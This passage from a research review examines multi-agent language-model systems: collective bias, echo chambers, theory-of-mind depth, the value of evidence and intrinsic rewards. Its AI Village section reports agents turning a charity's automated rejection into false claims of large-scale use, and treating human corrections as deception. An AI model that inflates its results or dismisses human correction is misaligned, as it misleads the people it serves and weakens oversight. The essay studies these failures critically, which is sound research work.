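Agents can also develop a group preference that does not show in their first choices. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) randomly paired agents from a population of 24. Each agent picked one of ten letters, and both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a larger population.

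The whole population settled on one letter with each of four models, and populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Some letters won far more often than others. Yet agents using two of the models, Llama-2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no significant preference among the ten letters when they had no memory. The researchers concluded that a collective bias can emerge even when individual agents are unbiased.

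That conclusion depends on testing agents only before they have any experience. In a version with two letters, M and Q, some agents failed to match their partners in both of their first two rounds, having used each letter once and seen a partner use each once. After one such history, agents chose M 85% of the time. After the same history with M and Q exchanged, they chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas unbiased agents would have chosen it 85% of the time as well.

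So each agent was biased in how it responded to experience. Researchers could have found this bias without a network by giving a single agent invented histories. Repeated contact between agents turned the bias into a group-wide convention. A developer who tests agents one at a time, each with an empty memory, would miss the bias.

After a population had settled on one letter, Ashery and colleagues also introduced agents that always used the other. Enough of these agents could overturn the convention, but it took more of them to displace a letter the population tended to favour. No choice of letter is true or false, so none of these populations made a shared error. But a group that responded unevenly to evidence about a factual question could settle on a falsehood in the same way.

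### False claims that become records

Agents that work together for weeks can also pass on errors through their notes. The AI Village, a long-running project, gives agents from several developers shared goals, computers and a group chat. It began with four agents and now has 27. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the project from an outside observer's viewpoint.

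Each agent regularly condenses its recent work into a memory file and compresses the file again when it gets too long. After a few rounds, a conclusion may survive without the doubts about it. The agent later reads the conclusion as settled, and other agents may build on it. Singer and colleagues' jurors had a similar problem because they treated the reasons they remembered as all the evidence there was.

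In one project, the agents built a website to help people check whether they qualified for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as evidence that the site was useful and decided to mention it in later messages. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the site to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

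In another case, agents spent a day looking for a document they had invented. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents thought the humans were trying to deceive them. In a history of the Village, one agent described this as the moment when the agents chose to trust their collective experience over official statements. This comes close to an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense, because the agents heard the correction but their shared story gave them a reason to dismiss it.

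These observations have no control group, and Kozobarich selected striking examples. They show that such errors happen among agents from different developers, but not how often, or whether one agent working alone would have made fewer. Kozobarich also describes a more controlled study in which agents received persuasive but false evidence from other agents during a group discussion and later recalled the false claims as facts.

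### Camps that come from the prompt

The evidence that language-model agents split into camps is weaker than the evidence that they make the same mistakes. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-Based Agents* (2024), Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues had agents with different personas discuss factual questions, and the agents moved towards the scientifically accurate answer. When the researchers prompted the agents to favour information that confirmed their views, the agents' opinions fragmented.

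Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a small social media platform with 500 agents that could post, repost and follow one another. They mainly used GPT-4o-mini, and two other models produced similar patterns. Each agent had a persona based on a respondent to a survey of American voters, including the person's party and ideology. The researchers measured how far the agents kept to their own side with the E–I index:

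(links between groups − links within groups) / all links

The index was −0.84 on average, which means that about 92% of links were between agents of the same political affiliation.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such divisions can arise without a recommendation algorithm. Their basic platform had a simple one, which filled half of each agent's feed with popular posts by agents it did not follow. But their conclusion still holds, because showing those posts in order of time instead of popularity did not make the network less divided. Hiding agents' biographies or showing more posts from the other side did not help much either. Promoting constructive posts was the most effective of the six changes they tried, but about 87% of links still stayed within the same affiliation.

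The simulation cannot show that agents form camps on their own, because the researchers assigned some agents to be Democrats and others to be Republicans before the first post. The model's training on human writing also gave it many examples of whom Democrats and Republicans follow. There was no control group of personas without political affiliations. Larooij and Törnberg set out to study human platforms, and they present their findings as a starting point for further research.

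A network of followers is also only part of an echo chamber. In *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers*, Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe (2026) count a group as an echo chamber only if its members hold similar views, listen mainly to one another, and do not grow further apart in their views over time. The E–I index concerns only the second condition. Studying simple rule-following agents, Kataoka and colleagues found that the third can make a large difference to the results. A coding error in how they measured it made every count of echo chambers in their original paper wrong.

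In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) reports that seven agents built on small language models and competing for a scarce resource usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. The models only predicted how many agents would try to use the resource next. A separate program grouped the agents, using a rule that favoured joining others with a similar tendency to follow or defy their model's prediction. The groups therefore differed in how they acted on predictions and did not hold opposed beliefs about a common question. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups through repeated interaction alone.

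## What an agent gains by modelling a rival's beliefs

The debating language models often adopted another agent's answer before working out why it differed from their own. An agent that models what others believe can learn more from them. It can infer the evidence behind an opinion, notice failures it would miss using only its own theory, and predict what others will do. The value of each depends on the situation and can be zero.

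### Recovering the evidence behind an opinion

Sethi and Yildiz's editor could work out what a referee had found only if she knew the referee's standards. Suppose a harsh referee, who expected a manuscript to deserve 3 out of 10, scores it 5 after finding evidence for a 7. An editor who expected a 6 would lower her estimate if she took the score at face value, but she should raise it if she knows how harsh the referee is. A rival who disagrees with an agent may therefore hold evidence in that agent's favour.

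In Sethi and Yildiz's model, an editor with no evidence of her own starts with an expected squared error of 1. Advice from the specialist in the earlier example reduces it to 0.57 if the specialist is a stranger, and to 0.33 if the editor knows the specialist's perspective exactly.

Being well connected does not guarantee knowing what others believe. In *Epistemic Networks*, Moldoveanu and Baum (2021) asked 11 academics at a North American management school what their colleagues believed about five factual statements, such as whether a proposed doctoral programme required courses in sociology. Correlations between accuracy and centrality in the school's networks ranged from −0.29 to 0.35, depending on the network and the measure of centrality. But with so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

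### When a separate model adds little

Suppose a traveller follows a local guide through the mountains. If he thinks she is never mistaken, he has little use for a separate model of her beliefs. He can expect her to take the route he thinks best, and if she turns left instead, he can conclude that left is better. If he thinks she is mistaken wherever they differ, he learns nothing about the route from her turn. He might still want to know what she believes so he can predict where she will go, just as a physician can predict a homeopath's choice of remedy.

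A separate model of the guide's beliefs is most useful when she is right about some things and wrong about others. She may know that a bridge has collapsed but not that a storm has closed a pass. The traveller has to work out which of her beliefs led to her choice of route before he can treat that choice as evidence about the bridge.

He also has to be able to use what he learns. If the guide says that the snow is "isothermal", he may believe her and still have no idea what it means for the route. He then knows one of her beliefs but still has to plan with his own cruder picture of the mountain.

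### Failures that show only beside a rival

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that the failures of an accepted theory often become visible only when it is compared with an incompatible alternative. He thought that working with only one theory at a time hides its anomalies, so scientists should develop and preserve competing theories. One of his examples was Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a liquid. It conflicts with the strict form of the second law of thermodynamics, but nobody could have shown this by measuring the heat a single particle exchanges. Physicists recognised the conflict with the help of a rival theory, which explained heat as the motion of molecules.

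Considering a rival's theory can show an agent that better predictions were possible. Suppose the agent's own theory gives each of ten observed results a probability of 0.3. From those probabilities alone, the agent can't tell whether its theory did poorly or as well as any theory could. If the rival theory gave each result a probability of 0.6, the ten results together favour the rival by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

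People can detect some of a theory's failures without a rival theory. If a theory predicts that 70% of patients will recover and only 30% of a large group do, something is wrong with the theory, whether or not anyone has a better one. Feyerabend's argument is strongest for theories that make imprecise predictions, and for failures that nobody would think to test for without knowing of a rival theory.

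### Two theories of combustion

In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) built a network model around Feyerabend's idea. A pluralist agent in this model keeps several rival theories, with separate estimates for each and a weight for how strongly it supports each one. A monist agent keeps a single set of estimates and fits everything it hears or observes into that set.

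The simulations use simplified versions of two theories from the late eighteenth century. According to the phlogiston theory, burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, so a solid should lose mass. According to the oxygen theory, they take up oxygen, so a solid should gain mass. Agents can observe the extent of combustion, the amount of gas taken up and the change in the solid's mass. At the start, both theories predict a value of 1 for the first two quantities, but for the change in mass the phlogiston theory predicts −1 and the oxygen theory predicts 1.

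Pluralist agents can exchange their beliefs within a theory, such as how much the mass should change if the phlogiston theory is right. They can also exchange their assessments of the support for a theory, meaning how strongly the evidence so far favours it over its rival.

In each round, an agent makes a new observation and combines its neighbours' messages with its own beliefs. It then scores each theory by how probable the theory made the new observation, and only afterwards revises the estimates within each theory. If it revised them first, a theory could absorb an awkward result and then take credit for predicting it. Let *z*ᵢ be agent *i*'s log odds for oxygen against phlogiston. The update is

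new *z*ᵢ = (1 − *α*) *z*ᵢ + *α* Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *z*ⱼ + log(*p*_O / *p*_P)

Here *p*_O and *p*_P are the probabilities (strictly, densities) that the two theories gave to the observation, *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight agent *i* gives agent *j*, and *α* sets how much agents share their support. When *α* is 0, support stays private. If the oxygen theory made an observation four times as probable as its rival did, an undecided agent with private support would move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, in favour of the oxygen theory.

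At the end of each round, the estimates within each theory drift partway back to their starting values, but the support for each theory does not. Hallgren and colleagues include this drift to represent lasting background commitments.

### Sharing estimates and sharing verdicts

In the first simulation, 16 agents observe everything and share both kinds of message. They see the solid lose mass for 80 rounds and then gain mass. They favour phlogiston at first, become uncertain after the change, and then switch to oxygen. The switch takes time because the new evidence has to outweigh the earlier support for phlogiston. A monist agent would only have revised its estimate of the mass change, without recording a change of explanation.

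The second simulation divides 16 agents into eight who observe only gas uptake and eight who observe only mass. The solid gains mass throughout. Each group gives 5% of its attention to the other. When agents share only their beliefs within each theory, the gas observers favour phlogiston and the mass observers favour oxygen, but both groups favour oxygen when agents also share their support for each theory. So two groups can communicate and still prefer opposite theories if they share what each theory predicts but not which one has more support.

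The gas observers prefer phlogiston because the model's coefficients make its initial forecast of gas uptake slightly narrower than its rival's, with a variance of 0.82 compared with 0.86. Both theories predict the same average uptake, which is also the true uptake, so the narrower forecast scores slightly better. An exact Bayesian who saw only gas uptake could never become more than 51% confident in phlogiston, because she would learn the true value under both theories and their forecasts would become equally good. In the simulation, the estimates keep drifting back to their starting values, so the same tiny advantage counts again in every round.

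Hallgren and colleagues also ran this simulation with monist agents. The two groups' numerical estimates remained different, even though monists have no theories to disagree about. An observer therefore cannot conclude that two communities hold rival theories just because their estimates differ.

A third simulation tests which messages spread a change of theory. For the first 80 rounds, the solid loses mass and all 24 agents observe everything. When the solid then begins to gain mass, four agents continue to observe everything, but the other 20 give gas and mass readings only 1% of their normal weight. Every agent hears from all the others.

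| What agents share after the change | Do the 20 weakly informed agents adopt oxygen within 520 rounds? | How well do those agents predict? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Baseline |
| Beliefs within theories | No, and they move towards it more slowly than with no sharing | Modestly better than with no sharing |
| Support for theories | Yes | Less well than when agents share both |
| Both | Yes, and sooner | Better than with shared support alone |

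Sharing beliefs within theories slowed the weakly informed agents down, probably because the informed agents' messages corrected the phlogiston theory's estimates as well as the oxygen theory's. With these corrections, the weakly informed agents' version of the phlogiston theory predicted their few clues better, so it lost support more slowly.

Shared support works because it passes on the informed agents' accumulated evidence. With *α* at 0.02, each agent moves 2% of the way towards the group's average log odds in every round. An agent with almost no evidence of its own therefore ends up about 50 rounds (1/0.02) behind that average. In another comparison, where agents shared both kinds of message, the change spread fastest when all agents were connected to each other or when an informed agent was at the hub, and more slowly between loosely linked communities.

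### How much the combustion model proves

Hallgren and colleagues conclude that network models of science probably cannot do without pluralist agents. This follows partly from the definitions, because a monist agent has no weights on rival theories and so could not share a verdict whatever happened in the simulations. The run with four fully informed agents compares pluralists who share different things and includes no monists, so it doesn't show that monists would have predicted the mass gain less well.

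The better-informed agents also happened to be right in that run. If misleading evidence had made a few agents confident in the wrong theory, the same messages would have spread their mistake. Sharing support helps most when the agents with the strongest evidence are also reliable.

Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They supply both theories in advance, and their agents cannot invent new ones or choose experiments. Both theories remain available throughout, so the simulations do not test whether agents benefit from preserving a theory that currently looks worse, as Feyerabend advised. They leave open how far language models can represent rival theories and keep track of which one the evidence favours.

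The model also assumes that agents agree on which theory is which and what each theory's terms mean. This removes much of the difficulty of understanding an unfamiliar model, such as the traveller's trouble with the guide's snow report. A pluralist agent represents a rival theory without needing to represent the rival who holds it, but to predict what that rival will do, it needs a model of the rival's mind.

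### How deep a model should go

Theory of mind is the capacity to represent what another agent believes and wants, even when this differs from one's own beliefs and wants. Researchers describe its depth in orders. A zero-order agent predicts an opponent's moves only from her past behaviour. A first-order agent also considers what the opponent expects him to do, and a second-order agent considers what the opponent thinks he expects her to do. In rock–paper–scissors, if Ann often plays rock, a zero-order Bob will play paper. A first-order Ann foresees this and plays scissors, and a second-order Bob foresees that and plays rock.

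de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated such agents in three versions of rock–paper–scissors and a bidding game that lasts several rounds. First- and second-order agents clearly beat opponents one order below them. Third-order agents were only marginally ahead, and fourth-order agents had an advantage only in special circumstances. In the bidding game, where scores run from −1 to 1, a third-order agent averaged more than 0.1 only against opponents that never learned.

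The third order adds little because second-order opponents respond to it by repeatedly changing strategy, which makes them hard to model. When a second-order agent finds that none of her predictions come true, she loses confidence in them and falls back on simple play. The third-order agent adjusts to exploit this, which makes him predictable again, so she returns to second-order reasoning. Each further order also multiplies the computation that nested models require.

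De Weerd and colleagues report that in simple games such as rock–paper–scissors, an agent seems to gain more from remembering what its opponent did than from representing what she thinks (theory of mind). In the bidding game, theory of mind brought benefits that memory did not. In all four games, though, a player who chooses at random breaks even on average against anyone, so modelling an opponent helps only if she has habits to exploit.

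Memory is also less useful in unfamiliar situations. An agent that has only recorded its opponent's moves cannot predict how she will play a new game, but one that has learned what she wants can. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (2016), Nikolaus Robalino and Arthur Robson argued that agents who learn others' preferences therefore have an evolutionary advantage when new games keep appearing.

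How much depth helps depends on whether agents compete or cooperate. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, paired agents of orders zero to four in repeated games of "hide and seek", where one player's gain is the other's loss, and "battle of the sexes", where both players gain by coordinating. Deeper agents won at hide and seek, although their margin shrank as the difference in depth grew, and simulated evolution eventually left only the deepest. In battle of the sexes, agents gained nothing from going beyond the second order, and simulated evolution ended with a mixture of first- and second-order agents.

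The hide-and-seek result is more favourable to deep reasoning than the results of de Weerd and colleagues' earlier study. The agents in the two studies learned in different ways, and Devaine and colleagues' agents had hundreds of rounds to learn about each other, compared with 20 or 50 in the main runs of the earlier study. Either difference may explain why the results differ.

The cooperative agents could also succeed without understanding each other accurately. Devaine and colleagues' agents always assume that a partner is less sophisticated than they are, so two second-order agents always misjudge each other. Typically, one decided that its partner was zero-order and the other that its partner was first-order. These different mistakes led them to behave in complementary ways, and they coordinated well.

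Limited depth is enough in other settings too. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij found that simulated traders made better deals with first-order theory of mind and better still with second-order, but that deeper reasoning brought diminishing returns. In *Evolution of a theory of mind* (2024), Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues studied the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns either to claim the larger share of a growing pot or to leave it to the other. Agents evolved limited reasoning about the other player, provided that they sometimes made reasoning mistakes.

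Modelling another mind can also help an agent choose whom to cooperate with. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that infers what others are like from their behaviour and cooperates with those it judges to be similar to itself. Cooperation emerged in their evolutionary simulations.

### Matching a partner's depth

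When agents reason only to a limited depth, an agent's best response depends on how deeply the other agent reasons. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) made this point about people in *Game Theory of Mind*. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested it with agents built on the language model Llama-3.3-70B, each with a fixed order of theory of mind from zero to two.

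In the simplest game, two agents choose A or B at the same time and each score 5 points if their choices differ. They play 15 rounds, remember only the partner's last choice, and start from a failed round. Pairs whose orders differed by exactly one scored the maximum of 75 points, and all other pairs scored 0. When two first-order agents played, each expected the other to switch after a failure, so neither switched and they failed every round.

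The same pattern appeared in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup. Pairs one order apart took 44 to 51 steps on average. Other pairs took between 84 and the maximum of 100.

The gap between 0 and 75 exaggerates the value of theory of mind, because a much simpler rule does nearly as well. If both agents tossed a coin after every failure and repeated their choice after every success, they would fail about once on average and score about 70. The mismatched agents scored nothing because they were too consistent to break out of a pattern. Mu and colleagues also tried a version with three options and more random outputs, in which mismatched pairs scored 40.5 to 66 points and matched pairs 46.5 to 74.

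They also built an adaptive agent, which estimates its partner's order by checking which order has best predicted the partner's moves. In the two-option game it scored between 70 and 75 with partners of any fixed order. But two adaptive agents that always relied on the best predictor so far scored 0 with each other. When they chose among the predictors at random, giving better ones more weight, they scored 68.

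In a wider Overcooked test, where some partners were programs not based on language models, the adaptive agents averaged 48 and 49 steps. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, with no explicit theory of mind, also averaged 49.

### Telling agents to think about each other

Instructing agents to consider one another has had less effect. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guesses a number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the guesses add up to a hidden target. Agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they need to take on different roles.

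A third of the groups got only the basic instructions. Another third also got personas, with names, occupations and personalities. The rest got personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess. Success rates did not differ significantly among the three conditions.

The instruction did make members' roles more distinct and the groups' collective behaviour more predictable. Riedl also estimated whether it helped indirectly by increasing synergy, the information about a group's future that agents provide jointly but not separately. The estimated indirect effect on success was 0.034, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.07 (*p* = 0.053). It is also uncertain whether the instruction increases synergy. In one of the main tests, 18% of groups with the instruction showed significant synergy, compared with 37% of basic groups and 44% of those with personas alone.

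Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. Because the instructed agents also had personas, the fair comparison is with groups that had personas alone.

| Model | Success with personas alone | Success with personas and instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 5.5% | −8.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59% | 61% | +2 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75% | 71% | −4 points |
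| Qwen3 | 71% | 58% | −13 points |

None of the four models shows a clear benefit. Chance could easily explain the two smaller differences, and the two larger ones are close to the usual threshold for significance.

The experiment is a weak test of what agents could gain by modelling each other. Agents had instructions to use binary search first and to consider the other agents only as a secondary approach. They also never saw each other's guesses, so they had almost no information to build a model from.

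The Qwen3 agents reacted worst to that lack of information. They often reasoned in loops, considering whether the others had changed their guesses, finding no way to tell, and starting again. To limit this, Riedl added a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they were re-evaluating it more than once.

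## Whether understanding rivals must be valued explicitly

An agent that wants to do well at its task already has a reason to understand a rival whenever doing so would help. Anyone who argues that builders should make artificial agents value this understanding for its own sake therefore has to show that the agents would otherwise understand their rivals too little.

The claim that agents must explicitly value understanding their rivals has no well-known original source. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) comes close when it notes that agents may need to understand one another's beliefs, preferences or strategies to do as well as possible together. It adds that this understanding can be implicit, since evolution and trial-and-error learning also adapt one agent's strategy to another's. Hallgren and colleagues suggest that an AI system meant to help science should be able to hold several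 theories at once and tell others how much it favours each. Both works call for an ability, but neither argues that agents must want to use it to understand their rivals.

An argument for that further step needs four premises:

1. Bounded agents cannot study every other agent's model, so they have to ration the effort.
2. They ration it in favour of agents they already know or agree with.
3. The group therefore loses evidence that only the neglected agents hold.
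4. An agent's own objective does not count that loss.

The conclusion is that builders should add a value for understanding rivals to an agent's objective. This doesn't quite follow, even if all four premises are true, because builders might prevent the loss in some other way. A more basic reply is that a rational agent already wants useful information, including information about a rival's model.

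### Why an ideal agent already wants to know

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Suppose a ship's captain has to choose between a northern and a southern route, exactly one of which will be free of storms. She earns 1 point if she picks the clear one. Based on her own methods, she is 70% confident that the northern route is clear. A rival forecaster, who uses a different theory of the weather, announces which route he expects to be clear. The table gives the probability of each combination of clear route and forecast, depending on how often he is right.

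| | He is right 90% of the time | He is right 70% of the time | He is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| North is clear, and he says north | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| South is clear, and he says north | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| North is clear, and he says south | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| South is clear, and he says south | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Her chance of choosing correctly after hearing him | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

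If she ignores him, she goes north and is right with probability 0.70. If she listens, she can choose the more likely route for each of his two possible announcements. When he is right 90% of the time, she is then right with probability 0.63 + 0.27 = 0.90.

Good's proof generalises this comparison. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the expected payoff of option *j* if the observation turns out to be *k*, multiplied by the probability of *k*. Then

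Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

On the left, the agent picks the best option for each observation, while on the right it has to pick one option for all of them. The two sides are equal only if a single option is at least as good as any other whatever the agent observes. So an ideal agent that could learn a rival's model without using any resources would want to do so if the model might change a decision, and its builders would not need to make it value understanding rivals explicitly.

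The proof assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and chooses its best option, and that observing doesn't change the payoffs. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion clearly false because of presuppositions like these. Rivals can easily violate the last assumption. If a landowner learns that a bidder has surveyed his land for minerals, he may refuse a price he would have accepted from an uninformed buyer. According to a received view that Wheeler describes as Bayesian lore, apparent exceptions like this one only involve a hidden cost of learning, here the lost sale.

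Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as an agent that can say only that a probability lies between 40% and 70%. Many bounded agents may be in that position. But the biggest gap between the theorem and real agents is that understanding a rival usually takes time and effort.

### A rival of unknown reliability

Now suppose the captain doesn't know how good the forecaster is. She thinks it equally likely that he is right 90% of the time and that he is right 50% of the time, so she expects him to be right 70% of the time. According to the middle column of the table, his announcement is worth nothing to her. If he says "north", she goes north as planned. If he says "south", her confidence in the northern route falls to exactly 50%, and she still loses nothing by going north.

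She would gain from knowing which kind of forecaster he is. If he is right 90% of the time, she can follow him and do as well. If he only guesses, she can ignore him and be right 70% of the time. On average she would be right 80% of the time, a gain of 0.1 points per voyage.

She can find out by studying his methods, but not in time for the present voyage. With 20 similar voyages to come, and a forecast from him for each, a far-sighted captain would give up as many as 2 points to study him. A captain who considers only the present voyage would give up nothing. She would make the same choice before every voyage, so she would never learn whether he is worth listening to. The editors Sethi and Yildiz describe can get stuck with familiar referees in much the same way.

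The obvious remedy for short-sightedness is a longer planning horizon, which does not require a new value. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error which actions earn reward, designers usually set a discount factor that determines how much later rewards count. The captain's 2 points are worth 0.79 with a discount factor of 0.9 per voyage, and 1.80 with a factor of 0.99.

She might not need to study his methods, because she could check his record instead. Checking one past forecast against its outcome would gain her 0.04 points per later voyage, and checking ten would gain her 0.088, out of a possible 0.1.

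A record of successes cannot always replace understanding, however. Suppose the forecaster is right 90% of the time on half the voyages and 50% on the other half, because his theory works only when the sea is warm. His overall record will settle at 70%, and however long it gets, his announcements will be useless to a captain who looks only at that number. If she understands that his theory is about warm water, she can follow him on the right voyages and gain the full 0.1 on average. She could also find the pattern by keeping separate records for warm and cold water, but she would first have to think of dividing them that way.

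Far-sighted agents can still neglect a good source if they underrate it. If the captain gives the forecaster only a 5% chance of being reliable, she expects to gain 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 points per voyage from knowing whether he is. That comes to 0.2 points over 20 voyages, which is the most she will give up to find out. If she doesn't find out and he is reliable, she misses out on 4 points. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because it defines the value of information by the agent's own expectations.

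But such a low estimate is often correct. If only one forecaster in 20 is any good, and the captain loses a point for studying each one, the captain should study none of them. Levy goes further in *Echoes of covid misinformation*, arguing that it is rational for people in an echo chamber to adjust their beliefs to those of the people around them. An artificial agent built to value understanding every rival could waste most of its effort on people who are guessing, and anyone could easily distract it by inventing new theories.

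### How much neglect costs a group

It is hard to deny that bounded agents must ration their effort, but whether they favour the familiar depends on how they ration it. Sethi and Yildiz's editors favour familiar referees because they look only one manuscript ahead, and Weatherall and O'Connor's agents favour those who agree with them because they treat disagreement as a sign of unreliability. An agent that rationed its effort by how much it could still learn about each source would start with unfamiliar sources.

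The harm to the group also varies. It was small among the simulated editors but is larger when a neglected agent alone has some piece of evidence, as in Hallgren and colleagues' simulation of observers who saw only gas or only mass.

*A social defense of strategic epistemic isolation* argues that voluntary isolation by some agents can even support a group's progress under specific conditions, partly because limited contact can prevent premature consensus. This counts against forcing agents to share everything, but it counts less against the design claim. The captain could understand the forecaster's theory completely and keep using her own, so both approaches would survive. The risk is that agents who understand a rival's evidence will usually act on it, and then they may all stop testing the same option.

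### When others would benefit

Even a far-sighted agent with accurate expectations can understand less than would be best for the group. Suppose studying the forecaster would use up 3 of the captain's points and gain her only 2, so she declines. Nine other captains, who sail less often, would each gain 0.5 from knowing how reliable he is, whoever finds out. The group would gain 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 points and lose 3, so studying him is rational for the group even though no single captain would gain enough to do it.

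Here the captain's own objective does leave out part of the loss, as in the fourth premise. Understanding rivals is not instrumentally rational for the captain, so the design claim cannot rest on the idea that it is for every agent. The case for building the value in is that it would serve others.

A bonus of just over 1 point for understanding the forecaster would change her decision. But if the bonus did not depend on how much others benefited, she would also give up 3 points to gain 2 when nobody else had any use for the result.

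Builders could instead let the others compensate her. If each of the nine gave her 0.2 points, she would end up 0.8 ahead and each of them 0.3 ahead, although each would prefer that only the other eight contribute. Builders could also train her on the whole group's payoff, which would make her count all 6.5 points. A developer that builds all the agents in a system can often do this. It may not need to train every agent this way, since Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer found in 2018 that training even one agent to care about others' rewards can significantly help a group.

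When agents share a reward, each may struggle to tell which part of the group's result came from its own actions. If studying a rival helps only 20 voyages later, and mostly helps others, trial-and-error learning may never connect the studying to the benefit. This is a practical reason to reward the studying itself.

### Working out when to think about a rival

Builders could let an agent decide whether to model a rival by metareasoning, that is, by reasoning about what is worth reasoning about. *Principles of Metareasoning* (Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, 1991) treats computations as actions, each worth doing if the expected improvement in the agent's eventual choice outweighs the loss from delaying it. An agent that followed this rule would model a rival for exactly as long as it expected a net benefit.

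Evaluating every possible sequence of computations would take far too long, so Russell and Wefald proposed approximations that consider one computation at a time. These have the same weakness as the short-sighted captain. Suppose she can run two independent checks on her forecast, each of which is right 65% of the time. One unfavourable result would lower her confidence in the northern route from 70% to 56%, which wouldn't change her choice, so neither check is worth anything alone. Two unfavourable results would lower it to 40% and send her south. Together the checks raise her chance of choosing correctly by 4 percentage points, but an agent that values them one at a time will run neither.

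*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) describes a related standard called bounded optimality, which asks for the best program that an agent's own architecture can run. That program might include a simple habit of studying unfamiliar rivals now and then, because following the habit takes less computation than working out each time whether studying a rival is worthwhile. This is probably the most plausible version of the design claim. The agent's builders would give it a direct interest in understanding its rivals, but would justify and limit that interest by its results.

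Active inference, the theory behind Albarracin and colleagues' simulated hashtag users, already includes an interest of this kind. Its agents choose actions with a low expected free energy:

*G* = −(expected information gain) − (expected log probability of the outcome under the agent's preferences)

In active inference, the designer expresses the agent's preferences as probabilities, so that preferred outcomes are treated as likely. In the captain's problem, learning which kind of forecaster she has yields one bit of information, and checking one of his past forecasts yields about 0.15 bits. An active-inference captain would therefore have a reason to study him even if she looked only one voyage ahead.

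How much success an agent will give up for information depends on how the designer writes its preferences. If a clear route is "10 times as probable" as a stormy one, the captain will give up as much as 30 percentage points of her chance of a clear route for one bit of information. If it is 1,000 times as probable, she will give up only 10. The information doesn't have to be useful. The result of a coin toss that affects nothing else is also worth one bit to her, if the toss is part of the world she models. Albarracin and colleagues' simulations also showed that a curious agent still neglects a rival from whom it wrongly expects to learn little.

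### Rewards for influencing others

Designers can also add an intrinsic reward to the reward an agent gets for its task. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for influencing one another's actions. This is among the closest experiments to what the design claim proposes, although the reward was for influence rather than understanding.

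An agent's influence is the gap between what another agent is likely to do given the first agent's action and what it would be likely to do if it didn't know that action. Suppose a second agent turns left 90% of the time if the first moves and 10% of the time if the first stays still, and that the first does each half the time. Without knowing which, the second would turn left 50% of the time. When the first agent moves, its influence reward is

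0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

The agents collected apples in two games. In one, somebody had to clean a river, and in the other, the agents shared a limited supply of apples. Each agent did better individually by being selfish, but the group did better if they cooperated. In all three of Jaques and colleagues' experiments, groups that received the influence reward eventually collected more than groups without it. One agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so another agent could tell from its movements that there were apples outside its own view.

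In the third experiment, each agent had a module that learned to predict the others' actions. Agents with this module but no influence reward did better than ordinary agents, and agents that also received the reward did better still. Learning to predict others was therefore useful even without a reward for acting on the predictions. Jaques and colleagues did not test a reward for predicting well, and we can't infer its effect from the further gain produced by the influence reward.

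*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the influence reward does not depend on whether anyone benefits. An agent would earn the same 0.37 for blocking the other agent's way as for showing it an apple. The paper's alternative rewards control over future states and lets the designer choose whose control counts, so an agent can act for itself or for others.

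Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative, but argue that rewarding only influence exerted through messages is safer, because a listener trained on its own task reward can ignore a useless message. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starts, agents influenced more by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in the river game and 0.34 in the other game. They caution that this may depend on repeated contact, since a liar who never meets its listener again loses nothing when the listener stops believing it.

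### Rewards for predicting beliefs

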